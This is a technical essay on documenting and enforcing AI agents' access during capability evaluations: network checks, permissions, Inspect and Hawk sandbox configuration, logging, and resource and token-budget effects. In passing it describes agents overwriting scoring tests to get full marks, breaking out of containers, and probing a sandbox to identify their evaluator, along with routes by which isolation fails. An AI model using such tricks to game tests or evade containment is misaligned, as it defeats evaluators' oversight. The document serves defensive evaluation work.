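To support an entry of "none", the evaluator should try to reach outside addresses from every machine the agent might take over, using both domain names and IP addresses. Blocking only domain name lookups would leave IP addresses reachable. The evaluator should also check whether the package server will fetch outside pages for the agent, and confirm that the same attempts succeed from a computer with internet access, since they could also fail because the chosen website was down.

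Permissions need similar care because a restriction may protect less than its name suggests. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its scoring tests in a password-protected archive but gave agents unrestricted access to the file system. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests without knowing the password and score 100% without solving any tasks. Reporting that the tests were password-protected would have been accurate but misleading unless the report also said that the agent's account could write to the folder containing them.

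If the agent uses live services, the record should give the dates of the runs. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's measured success rate in that section by 28 percentage points. Without dates, a reader might mistake the effect of a website change for a difference between two models.

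A limit of 20 million tokens is also hard to interpret unless evaluators state how they count tokens. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If the limit counts everything sent, an agent that takes n steps uses 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens and can complete only 140 steps. If it counts each token once, the same limit allows 10,000 steps, although an eight-hour time limit would probably end the run sooner. Evaluators likewise need to state whether the time limit includes time the agent spends waiting for a busy server.

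"Safeguards off" is also ambiguous, because it can mean testing a different version of the model. An evaluator can switch off a classifier that runs beside the model, but refusal training is part of the model itself, so the developer has to supply a version without it. That version may also differ in ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two chemical and biological evaluations, an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them. The record should identify the exact version tested and treat each safeguard separately.

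The entry for human help covers help given before the test and during a run. Before the test, people may spend weeks improving the prompts and scaffold, and readers need to know this to judge whether a criminal could do the same. During a run, someone may answer the agent's questions, approve an action or repair a broken machine. The entry also covers automatic replies, such as the one that GPT-6 Astra sometimes took as approval in UK AISI's supply-chain test.

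### A completed record

The record below is for the three-machine capability test and uses the access already chosen for it. The check results and run events are invented to show how much detail is needed.

| Field | What a sufficient entry contains | Entry for the three-machine test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat actor | The ability under test, the actor and the actor's resources | Retrieve a file from the file server; a criminal who controls one employee's workstation and has a model without working safeguards |
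| Model and safeguards | Exact version; state of refusal training, classifiers and monitors; number of refusals | Pre-release version of 3 September 2026 with reduced refusal training; classifiers off; monitor records but blocks nothing; no refusals |
| Scaffold and tools | Name and version of the scaffold; every tool, including those on the model provider's servers | Inspect's standard agent, with its version number; command line on the workstation; no browser; provider's web search and code execution off |
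| Network | Every reachable machine; tests of the limits and their results | Three company machines and a package server. Internet: none. Before each run, attempts to reach two outside sites by name and number failed from all four machines and succeeded from a control computer. The package server did not relay requests |
| Packages | Source, date and whether changes persist | Selected Python packages, frozen on 1 September 2026; new copy for each run |
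| Permissions and credentials | Each account and what it can read, change or administer | Ordinary user on the workstation, with a new password for each run; no server accounts; no access to the scoring program |
| Sandbox computing power | Processors, memory and graphics processors | Workstation: 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory, no graphics processor |
| Budget | Time, tokens and attempts, with counting rules | 8 hours from the first command, including waiting time; 20 million tokens, each counted once; 10 runs |
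| Instructions | The prompt, or at least its statement of scope | Company machines are targets; package server is for downloads only; no attempts to leave the network |
| Human help | Preparation before the test; answers, approvals and repairs during it | 40 hours of work on prompts, using a practice network; no answers or repairs during runs; one extra run abandoned after a hardware fault and started again |
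| Used access | What the logs show, what they cover and any departure from the plan | Logs cover all traffic between machines and all blocked traffic. No outside connection; in run 7 the agent tried one outside address and failed |

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet every STREAM criterion even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to find the flaws. For example, the entry for computing power lets a reader who thinks the agent needed a graphics processor see that it had none and give less weight to its failures.

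The evaluator should complete the record, except for the results, before the first run. Samwald and colleagues argue that by the time a provider notices a serious incident, the relevant information may be lost, overwritten or scattered. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model within five days of learning of the involvement. If an agent under test caused such a breach, a provider with a finished record could look up the agent's permissions immediately instead of possibly having to reconstruct them from machines it had already deleted.

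### Objections to publishing the record

A detailed record could help someone attack the test environment, because it describes the machines around a capable agent, the software that confines the agent and the traffic that the monitors can see. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, that a protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works, partly answers this concern. But test environments often contain undiscovered errors, which a detailed record makes easier to find. The evaluator can avoid most of the danger by publishing the results of the checks and withholding the configuration. Readers would still learn, for example, that no machine could reach the internet, which is of little use to an intruder.

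Publication can also spoil a test by revealing its tasks. If the target file's location or a solution appears online, later agents may look it up or learn it in training. In the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues encourage builders to publish their data but also to prevent contamination. The Canadian AI Safety Institute favours maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", as UK AISI calls it in summarising the argument. Evaluators would explain their purpose and method but withhold sensitive datasets and techniques for bypassing safeguards.

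This objection is weak for most of the access record. Readers can learn that an agent had eight hours, an ordinary user account and no internet connection without learning how to find the file. The prompt is an exception because its exact wording may reveal the task or help future models recognise it, so a public record could summarise the scope instructions instead. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also lists the context of use among the details to disclose, such as whether the test represents a typical or malicious user, which an evaluator can state without revealing any task.

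Companies may regard their scaffolds, prompts and elicitation methods as trade secrets. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that developers need not publish proprietary or hazardous details. A developer can instead give these details to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then provides a statement for the model report. Without that statement, readers have only the company's word, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning about safety evidence that companies control.

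An outside statement is only as informative as the checking behind it. "An independent institute reviewed our methods" could mean that somebody read a summary. Readers can better judge what the institute knows if the statement says, for example, that it "inspected the network settings and repeated the connection tests on two of the ten runs." A company has a much stronger case for keeping a scaffold's code secret than for withholding a time limit or the presence of a web browser, so it claims too much if it withholds its whole access record as a trade secret.

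The work of reporting is a more serious problem for small teams. McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers often write model reports under commercial time pressure, and they tried to limit the work by asking about existing practices. They provide a three-page template and let developers describe shared methods once for several evaluations. They also found that many criteria need only a few sentences. The EU Code allows smaller companies to give less detail. Evaluation software can automatically fill in some fields of an access record, such as memory limits and package versions.

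Checking the network and reading the logs will still take time, especially if a benchmark has hundreds of tasks with different environments. Writing one record for each common configuration, with a list of exceptions, would reduce the work. An evaluator who can't check every environment can test a sample and report its size. "Internet: none, tested in 20 of 300 environments" is weaker evidence than a complete check, but much better than writing only "sandboxed".

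### Full and public versions

Most of these objections are to publishing the record rather than keeping it, so the evaluator can keep a full version and publish a short one. The EU Code (Samwald et al.) similarly requires providers to give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law demands them. Providers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove material that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release.

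For the three-machine test, the public version could read:

> We gave the agent ten runs of up to 8 hours and 20 million tokens each, counting each token once. It had a command line on a simulated office computer, an ordinary employee's login and a frozen copy of selected Python packages, but no browser or graphics processor. It could reach two company servers and a package server. It had no internet access. Our test connections to the internet failed from all four machines before every run, and the logs contain no outside connection, though the agent tried one outside address in run 7 and failed. We used a model version with reduced refusal training and switched off its classifiers. Nobody helped the agent during a run. We abandoned one extra run after a hardware fault.

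This takes little more than a hundred words and reveals neither the solution nor the design of the network controls. The full version would add the package list, network settings, prompts, test results, logs and transcripts, which a regulator or auditor could use to check the public statements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims in appropriate contexts, and a full access record would give those assessors specific details to confirm.

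Outside evaluators may also need to protect their material from the model's developer, which could use stored inputs and outputs to learn the tasks and train later models on them. Under the EU Code, signatories may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing these inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. The evaluator may therefore be the only party with all the transcripts, and should keep the full record with them.

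Readers of the short version of the record have to trust that the full one exists and that nobody has rewritten it since the test. The evaluator can partly address this by publishing a hash of the full record, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the text. An auditor who later receives the record can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the record is the same document, but not that its entries were true. To verify the entries, the auditor would have to compare them with the configuration files and logs, or repeat the checks on a rebuilt copy of the environment.

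## How evaluation software restricts and records access

An auditor who compares an access record with the configuration files and logs behind it has to know what those files control. In Inspect, leaving out one configuration line can give a container internet access without any error message, and the container's network settings do not apply to some tools. METR runs its own tests on Hawk, a cloud platform for Inspect evaluations that blocks network access unless someone grants it.

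### What runs inside the sandbox

Inspect runs as an ordinary program on the evaluator's computer and calls the model from there. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool's code runs in this main process, and only the operations it performs through the `sandbox()` function run in the isolated environment. For example, when a model calls the standard `bash` tool, only the shell command runs in the container.

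This arrangement keeps the agent's commands away from the scoring code and the model provider's API key, but it also gives a tool's own code the evaluator's network connection. If an evaluator writes a tool that downloads a web page with a Python library and returns the text, the tool works even when the container has no network, because the download never passes through the container. UK AISI notes that the container's network setting does not affect Inspect's `web_search` tool either. An agent with a shell in an offline container and `web_search` in its tool list can still look up answers online. To bring a custom tool under the container's restriction, its author has to send the download command through `sandbox()`.

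UK AISI says that sandboxed agents may in future try to reach the Python code in Inspect's main process through injection attacks, which trick a program into treating data as instructions. It says it is considering defences. This is a reason for tool authors to treat every file and every line of output from the sandbox as untrusted.

Inspect's built-in `local` sandbox option provides no isolation, because it runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* advises using it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. METR rejects it on Hawk at every security level, because the agent's commands would have access to the evaluation program's credentials and files. If an access record lists "Inspect sandbox: local", the auditor should ask what outer sandbox, if any, the evaluation ran in.

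### Tooling, host and network

Different parts of an Inspect evaluation control the three axes of UK AISI's sandboxing protocol. The task's code lists the agent's tools. The sandbox provider, the add-on that creates containers or virtual machines, determines how well the host machine is isolated. The provider's configuration file sets the network rules. A strong setting on one axis does not make up for a weak one on another. An agent in a well-isolated virtual machine with an open internet connection is unlikely to damage the evaluator's computer, but it can still attack someone else's website. UK AISI intends its toolkit and guidance to help the senior person responsible for an evaluation and its technical lead make decisions together, case by case.

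The toolkit offers three providers. Docker Compose is the easiest to begin with because it starts several containers on one machine from a single file. Kubernetes manages containers across many machines. It takes more work to adopt but suits more complex environments and large numbers of runs, since it can start and stop containers as demand changes. UK AISI's *inspect-k8s-sandbox 0.4.0* (2026) warns that the plugin, which the institute designed for its own infrastructure, may need adapting to another organisation's cluster. Proxmox runs virtual machines, and UK AISI recommends it for high-risk evaluations.

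Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own. In its SandboxEscapeBench tests, UK AISI found that advanced models could often break out of containers with common configuration mistakes when prompted to try. A container alone may therefore not hold a capable agent. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* describes an alternative based on microVMs, which are small, fast-starting virtual machines. An agent inside a microVM can still build and run containers, but it uses a copy of Docker that exists only in that virtual machine, and the agent cannot see the host's containers.

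### How a container gains internet access by accident

If a task's folder contains no Docker configuration, or only a Dockerfile (the instructions for building a container), Inspect generates a Compose file. This file includes the line `network_mode: none`, so the container has no network access. If the evaluator supplies a Compose file, Inspect uses that instead. Without the `network_mode: none` line, Docker Compose defaults to a private network with outbound internet access.

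An evaluator can easily give an agent internet access by accident. Suppose a task has only a Dockerfile, and the agent's programs keep running out of memory. The evaluator adds a short Compose file that raises the memory limit but contains no network setting. Inspect finds the new file automatically, and the container is online from the next run. If scores then rise, the evaluator will probably attribute the increase to the extra memory.

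Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults are meant to prevent this kind of error, in which an omission grants access. Writing a network setting in every Compose file avoids it. UK AISI recommends `network_mode: none` unless the evaluation needs a network, and an internal network if the containers only need to reach each other.

A single file may not show everything a run could access, because Inspect accepts sandbox settings for the evaluation command, the task or an individual sample (one problem in the dataset). When both use Docker, a sample's Compose file takes precedence over the task's, so the evaluator also has to check the samples for exceptions.

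The same Compose file can also have different effects on different platforms. On its Kubernetes clusters, Hawk translates the file into its own network rules, which block internet access by default. On a developer's laptop, Hawk uses Docker with its default settings. The table compares the two platforms for a task that sets its own network rules.

| Network setting in the Compose file | Docker | Hawk on Kubernetes |
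|---|---|---|
| Nothing written | Outbound internet | No internet; the containers can reach each other |
| `network_mode: none` | No network | No network |
| A network marked `internal: true` | Only containers on that network | Only containers on that network |
| `network_mode: bridge` | Outbound internet through a network shared with other Docker containers | Internet for every container in the sandbox except those set to `none` |

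A researcher who tries a task on a laptop and then runs it on the cluster may therefore get different scores from the same file. The first row shows the most likely cause, because nothing in the file indicates that the network matters.

### Users, shared folders and budgets

Commands in an Inspect sandbox run as the container's default user unless the tool specifies another. If that user is root, the agent has full control of its container. The evaluator can set an ordinary user instead, but may need to do so separately for each tool. If the shell runs as an ordinary employee and a custom file-reading tool runs as root, the agent can use that tool to read files that the shell cannot open. UK AISI tells tool authors to specify the same user throughout, because Inspect does not infer it from the other tools. UK AISI also warns evaluators not to rely on an ordinary account to contain a hostile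 model, since a capable one may gain root access in its container. The choice of user mainly makes the simulated workstation realistic.

An agent that can write to a folder shared with the host might edit the Compose file inside it and give later runs more privileges than the evaluator intended. Inspect therefore blocks Docker mounts (shared folders) that allow writing to the host, but permits read-only ones. An evaluator can lift the block with the setting `unsafe_allow_writable_host_mounts`, which a reviewer can search for in the configuration. The check covers only mounts, so a container with special privileges or direct access to the host's devices can still affect the host.

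Containers without a network can exchange files through a shared Docker volume, a storage area that Docker manages. UK AISI gives an example with two offline containers. An access record that lists only network connections would omit this route.

Compose files also set the number of processor cores and the amount of memory. Docker treats the processor setting as a maximum and doesn't reserve the cores, so the agent may get less than the recorded amount. By default, Inspect allows twice as many Docker sandboxes at once as the computer has processors. On an eight-core machine, all ten runs of the three-machine test could start together, each with a limit of four cores for its workstation. If all ten agents ran heavy programs at the same time, each would get 0.8 of a core on average, even before counting the servers. Setting Inspect's `max_sandboxes` option to two would give each agent close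 to the recorded four cores, but the test would take longer.

Inspect can also end a sample when it reaches a limit on tokens, time or messages. If an evaluator leaves a message limit in place from an earlier test, the agent has a budget that the claim does not mention, and an agent that works in many small steps may reach it before the other limits. The software must also count each token only once, as the three-machine record does. The evaluator can check this by comparing the running total with the length of the conversation after a few steps of a practice run.

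### A configuration for the three-machine test

The Compose file below builds the three company machines and the package server, with the access that the threat model required. The image names are invented.

```yaml
services:
  default:                       # employee's workstation: the agent's shell
    image: example-workstation:1.0
    user: employee               # ordinary account, not root
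    init: true
    command: tail -f /dev/null   # keeps the container running
    cpus: 4.0
    mem_limit: 16gb
    environment:                 # install Python packages from the local copy
      PIP_INDEX_URL: http://packages:8080/simple/
      PIP_TRUSTED_HOST: packages
    networks: [office]

  web:                           # internal web server
    image: example-web:1.0
    cpus: 1.0
    mem_limit: 2gb
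    networks: [office]

  files:                         # file server with the target file
    image: example-files:1.0
    cpus: 1.0
    mem_limit: 2gb
    networks: [office]

  packages:                      # Python packages as of 1 September 2026
    image: example-packages:2026-09-01
    cpus: 1.0
    mem_limit: 2gb
    networks: [office]           # no shared volume: a fresh copy for each run

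networks:
  office:
    internal: true               # machines reach each other, not the internet
```

The last line provides most of the containment by keeping the agent offline. Setting `network_mode: none` on each machine would also have done this, but it would have cut the workstation off from the servers. Each machine has to name the `office` network, because Docker would otherwise connect the machine to the default network, which has internet access.

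Inspect creates a new set of containers for every sample, so each run starts its own package server from the same image. A volume with a fixed name would undo this separation, so Inspect blocks it unless the evaluator turns on the same `unsafe` setting that permits writable host folders.

The test also needs a new password and target string for each run, so the evaluator can write ten samples instead of repeating one sample ten times. Inspect can copy a different target file to the `files` machine at the start of each sample, and it can insert a sample's own values, such as a password, into the Compose file.

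Some of the agreed access belongs in the task's Python code instead of the Compose file. The evaluator uses that code to set the time limit to 28,800 seconds and give the agent `bash` but not `web_search`. An image's label can point to a different image after its publisher releases an update, so UK AISI suggests fixing the image by its digest, a hash of its contents. The access record can include the same digest.

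These are containers, so the file suits practice runs and threat models in which the agent stays an ordinary user. The version in which the agent may take over the workstation needs the same layout built with virtual machines.

### Hawk and the right to grant internet access

In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Mischa Spiegelmock of METR says that Inspect is "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and that METR built its cloud platform, Hawk, on top of it. Hawk keeps Inspect's separation between the trusted evaluation process and the untrusted sandbox. The evaluation process, which METR calls the runner, holds only a short-lived token that identifies the user, and it sends model calls to an intermediate service instead of using the model provider's key directly. Hawk rejects any configuration that contains a provider key, and the sandbox does not even have the intermediate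 service's address.

On Hawk, a user launches a batch of tasks, called an eval set, with one configuration file. At the *standard* level, each task's own files determine its internet access. At the *strict* level, the eval set determines that access, and the task cannot add more. The strict level is useful when an evaluator runs somebody else's benchmark, whose author may have allowed internet access for convenience. The organisation that operates Hawk can make *strict* the default for everyone.

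If a benchmark's Compose file specifies full internet access and a researcher launches the benchmark at strict without permitting any hosts, Hawk stops the eval set with an error as it starts, before the agent acts. The researcher can then permit particular hosts or remove the setting from the task. The error delays the researcher by a few minutes, whereas silently granting access could put a capable agent online for hours.

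Hawk is less strict when the task and the researcher partly disagree about which hosts to allow. If the task asks for two hosts and the researcher permits only one, Hawk uses the researcher's list and raises no error. Connections to the missing host then fail during the runs, which a reader could mistake for the agent's incompetence. METR therefore advises starting with one small run and checking its logs before launching the rest.

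Internet access on Hawk applies to the whole sandbox. If the evaluator connected the workstation in the three-machine test to the internet, the web server and file server would be online too. Setting `network_mode: none` on the file server would keep it offline but also cut it off from the workstation. Hawk rejects any Compose file that specifies a combination Hawk cannot enforce, such as one machine online and another only on an internal network.

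These network rules do not cover web search that runs on the model provider's servers. Operators can turn on a separate restriction that rejects model requests using such tools in strict eval sets with restricted credentials. The error message names the rejected tool but omits the setting that would allow it because, as METR explains, the caller may be the model under evaluation.

Hawk can also let an agent use a credential without seeing it. If a task needs files from a private repository, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the access token to requests that match a rule written by the evaluator. The rule limits the requests to certain addresses, even if the token's owner can reach more. METR notes that a web page that repeats a request's headers would still reveal the token to the agent.

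### How stronger isolation can change a result

Hawk's strict level runs sandboxes on a hardened runtime, software that puts a boundary between the agent's programs and the host's kernel. One such runtime, gVisor, handles the programs' requests in a substitute kernel. Others give the sandbox its own kernel in a microVM. METR also lets evaluators combine a hardened runtime with the standard level, which adds the boundary without changing the containers' privileges. That combination would suit the version of the three-machine test in which the agent may try to become the workstation's administrator. The task's own file would again control the network, so the evaluator would have to review that file more carefully.

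The boundary can slow the agent down. On the Kata microVM runtime, a more restrictive network mode records each program before it starts. In METR's measurements on half a processor core, a loop that started programs one after another managed about 35 starts a second in this mode and about 410 in the open mode, or roughly 1 million instead of 12 million over eight hours. The gap closed when 64 loops ran at once, so the slowdown would mainly affect agents that work in sequence, which might run out of time.

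Chromium's built-in sandbox, which is on by default, does not work on another of Hawk's microVM runtimes, and none of the hardened runtimes can use a graphics processor. In one configuration that sends all internet traffic through a proxy, every port of an outside computer appears open, so an agent that scans for open ports before choosing a target would get useless results.

An evaluator who moves a test to a safer runtime should rerun the reference solution there and name the runtime in the access record. Otherwise a reader may compare scores from two runtimes and attribute the difference to the models.

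### Checks before a run

Hawk enforces its network rules but doesn't automatically test them before a run, and METR asks users to inspect the settings themselves when isolation matters. That inspection needs to cover the final, generated settings, because the file the evaluator wrote may not have taken effect. But when Hawk routes traffic through its proxy, the usual list of permitted hosts is empty and the real list is in the proxy's policy, so a reviewer who saw only the empty list could wrongly conclude that the sandbox was offline.

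For an Inspect test on Docker, the evaluator can run one sample with the `--no-sandbox-cleanup` option, which leaves the containers running after the sample ends. Docker can then list each container's user, limits and mounts, and the networks it joined. Comparing this list with the access record takes a few minutes for four machines and would expose a forgotten network line.

Connection tests need a control inside the sandbox to show that the test command works there, in addition to the control computer in the three-machine record. Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy*, an example from a Kubernetes project, uses two sandboxes. A network rule allows the first to reach GitHub but blocks the second. The same download command succeeds in the first and fails in the second, then succeeds in the second after a new rule allows it access. This later success rules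 out a broken sandbox as the cause of the earlier failure.

In the three-machine test, each machine should first fetch a page from the package server and then use the same command to try to reach outside addresses. If the file server lacks the download program, the first step fails and reveals the problem. Without that step, every outside attempt would fail because the program is missing, and the machine would appear to be offline. The list of forbidden destinations should include the host computer's address, because a rule that blocks the internet may leave services on the host reachable.

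The evaluator can have the task attempt outside connections after Inspect has prepared the containers and before the first model call, and stop with an error if one succeeds. Running the check then covers the environment the agent will use, including any changes made by the set-up script. Tools that run outside the container need a separate check, in which the evaluator reads the tool list and determines where each tool's code runs.

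A sandbox that blocks every forbidden connection can still reveal a great deal to the agent inside it. UK AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in an environment with no external network access apart from internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out what it could. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, mapped part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of research activity. Some clues came from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. Such leaks matter especially in propensity tests, because an agent that finds the name of a testing institute has good reason to suspect that it is being tested. Before a propensity test, evaluators should search the sandbox for names, addresses and certificates that the scenario does not explain.

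### Checks after a run

Network logs are the most direct evidence of the access an agent used, but evaluators often have to set up the logging in advance. Docker's ordinary container logs contain programs' output but not their network connections. For the three-machine test, the evaluator would need to capture traffic on the `office` network from the host, where the agent cannot edit the record.

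Hawk's proxy logs the host, path and result of each request it forwards, along with the rule that permitted it. It also logs refused requests, up to a maximum number. METR describes this log as best effort, meaning that records can go missing. The usual command for viewing logs omits it, so an operator has to retrieve it from an archive. When an eval set permits the whole internet, most types of sandbox bypass the proxy and produce no request log. The agents with the widest access are therefore the least documented, and an evaluator who needs to know what they did online must add another form of logging.

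Transcripts record details that the network log lacks, such as the agent's stated reason for a connection. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists two tools for searching them, Inspect Scout and Docent. A reviewer might search for web addresses, download commands and passages in which the agent mentions a published solution. The reviewer can first test the search on a practice transcript that contains a deliberate connection attempt.

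A transcript can also leave out some of an agent's access. If the agent writes and runs a program, the transcript contains the program's text and output but not necessarily every connection the program made. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes also keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output. UK AISI warns that this truncation raises no error, so an early line about a download could be lost from a long output without warning.

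The transcript and the network log are most useful together. If the agent writes that it downloaded a file but the network log has no matching connection, the claim may be false, the log may be incomplete, or the download may have gone through a tool outside the container. The tool calls in the transcript usually show which. If the network log contains a connection missing from the transcript, a program probably made it, and the reviewer should look for the command that started the program.

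Failures need reviewing too, because infrastructure faults can look like an agent's lack of ability. When a command times out, it may have run too long, or the sandbox may have stopped responding. Inspect lets a sandbox provider label the cause. UK AISI suggests that scoring programs count a timeout as a wrong answer only if the command ran too long, and report an unresponsive sandbox as an error. Older providers do not supply the label, so a scorer may still treat every timeout as the agent's failure.

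Inspect normally deletes the containers at the end of a task. Anyone who wants to check their final state, for example to see whether the agent changed its own permissions, has to keep the containers or copy the relevant files first.

### What an Inspect log adds to the access record

An Inspect log contains the conversation, the tool calls and the settings that Inspect used. It can supply much of an access record automatically, but not some entries about events that happened before Inspect started or that it had no way to record.

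| Field of the access record | In the Inspect log | For the evaluator to add |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat actor | Nothing, unless the evaluator writes it into the task's description | The whole entry |
| Model and safeguards | Name of the model requested; refusals in the conversation | Exact version behind the name; classifiers and monitors on the provider's side |
| Scaffold and tools | Inspect's version; the tools offered to the model; each tool call | Where each tool's code runs |
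| Network | Type of sandbox and its configuration or the name of the file | The rules actually in force; results of connection tests, unless the task runs them |
| Packages and images | Installation commands that the agent ran | Image digests; date and contents of the package copy |
| Permissions and credentials | Commands and their error messages | Users, passwords and what each credential permits |
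| Computing power | Limits written directly into the task's configuration | Limits in separate files; the share the agent really received |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and messages; amounts used | The counting rules in plain words |
| Instructions | Full prompts and later messages | Which statements of scope the network also enforced |
| Human help | Messages that a person added during the run | Preparation before the test; repairs to the machines |
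| Used access | Commands sent into the sandbox and the output returned | Connections made by programs; activity on the provider's servers |

The network row is the easiest to misread. A log may record that the sandbox used Docker and a file called `compose.yaml` without recording the file's contents. If someone changes the settings in that file after the test, an auditor who opens it will see settings that differ from those used in the test. The evaluator should save a copy of the file with the log and include both in the full record before publishing the record's hash.

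A second, independent record can catch errors in the Inspect log. In the *Engineering Playbook*, UK AISI describes a software layer between its researchers and the model providers that lets an organisation audit model calls and control their cost. If such a layer counts the tokens for each run, an auditor can compare its totals with the log's. A large difference could mean that the two systems count repeated text differently, or that some model calls happened outside the logged run.

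## Experiments on how tools, resources and budgets change results

An access record is useful only if the conditions it lists can affect results. Experiments show that many of them can, by widely varying amounts. Extra tools did not change accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, while a change of scaffold raised one model's score on a set of puzzle games by as much as 80 percentage points.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) expresses a model's expected success rate as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), where M is the model, π the protocol for using it, D the distribution of tasks, I the information the model can see, E the environment, H the harness and B the budget. A measured rate estimates A for one combination of these and is not a fixed property of the model. In a controlled experiment, the evaluator changes one item and keeps the rest the same. If two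 scores for the same model differ in harness, budget and number of attempts, nobody can tell from the scores alone which of these caused the gap.

Scores also vary between runs of the same configuration. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run selected. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of their difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, so two identical configurations would differ by more than about 4 points one time in twenty.

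### Processor cores and memory

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on computing resources. Anthropic ran it after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line environment, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

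The benchmark recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task, but container software needs both a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief rise in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's sandbox provider tolerated such rises. The two sets of scores therefore came from runs with the same declared resources but different enforced limits.

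Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. From strict enforcement to three times the recommended amounts, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001), but the success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40). Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. From three times the recommended amounts to no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of that gain. The rest came from approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

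On one task, changing the memory limit could reverse the ranking of two AI models. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory.

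Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench. Anthropic tested 227 problems, with 10 attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points as memory increased from the baseline to five times that amount. Anthropic gives no significance test. If each memory level had 2,270 independent attempts and a success rate of about 75%, the standard error of the difference between two levels would be about 1.3 points. Using the same problems at each level reduces the error, and scores rose at every step, but the evidence is weaker than for Terminal-Bench.

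Anthropic found that the effect ran in the same direction in several of its own models, but it has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It has also noticed, but not formally measured, that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when demand is high. It recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

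An entry such as "16 GB of memory" should therefore state whether the amount is a guarantee, a limit or both. In the three-machine configuration, the `mem_limit` line sets only a limit. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources in version 4.0. They ran tasks with plenty of headroom, then chose amounts that don't affect the final scores. This method suits a general benchmark, but if the claim concerns an agent on an ordinary office computer, the evaluator should keep that computer's limits even if they lower the score.

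### Token budgets

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with the security company Irregular, of whether agents could use much larger budgets than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condenses earlier conversation so that long runs can continue. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than earlier models did.

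The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.3 doublings. If each doubling added 3 points, the score would rise by about 13 points, but another 13 would require 1 billion tokens.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the comparison to other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of academic questions, performance improved by about 22% with budgets up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little where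 feedback is weak.

The token budget also limits how long a task an agent can finish. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, UK AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Tokens grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, with considerable variation, so a task that takes a person 20 times as long needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens. No model UK AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. UK AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in its range experiments and thinks larger budgets would probably still improve performance.

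The token budget affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. For the most advanced models, UK AISI's estimate of the time horizon at 80% reliability on cyber tasks rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of it, so a forecast based on the smaller budget would predict slower improvement.

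UK AISI still limits some comparisons to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, models succeed so often on its narrower cyber tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. Evaluators can use a deliberately low token budget to rank models, provided readers do not mistake the results for the most the models can do.

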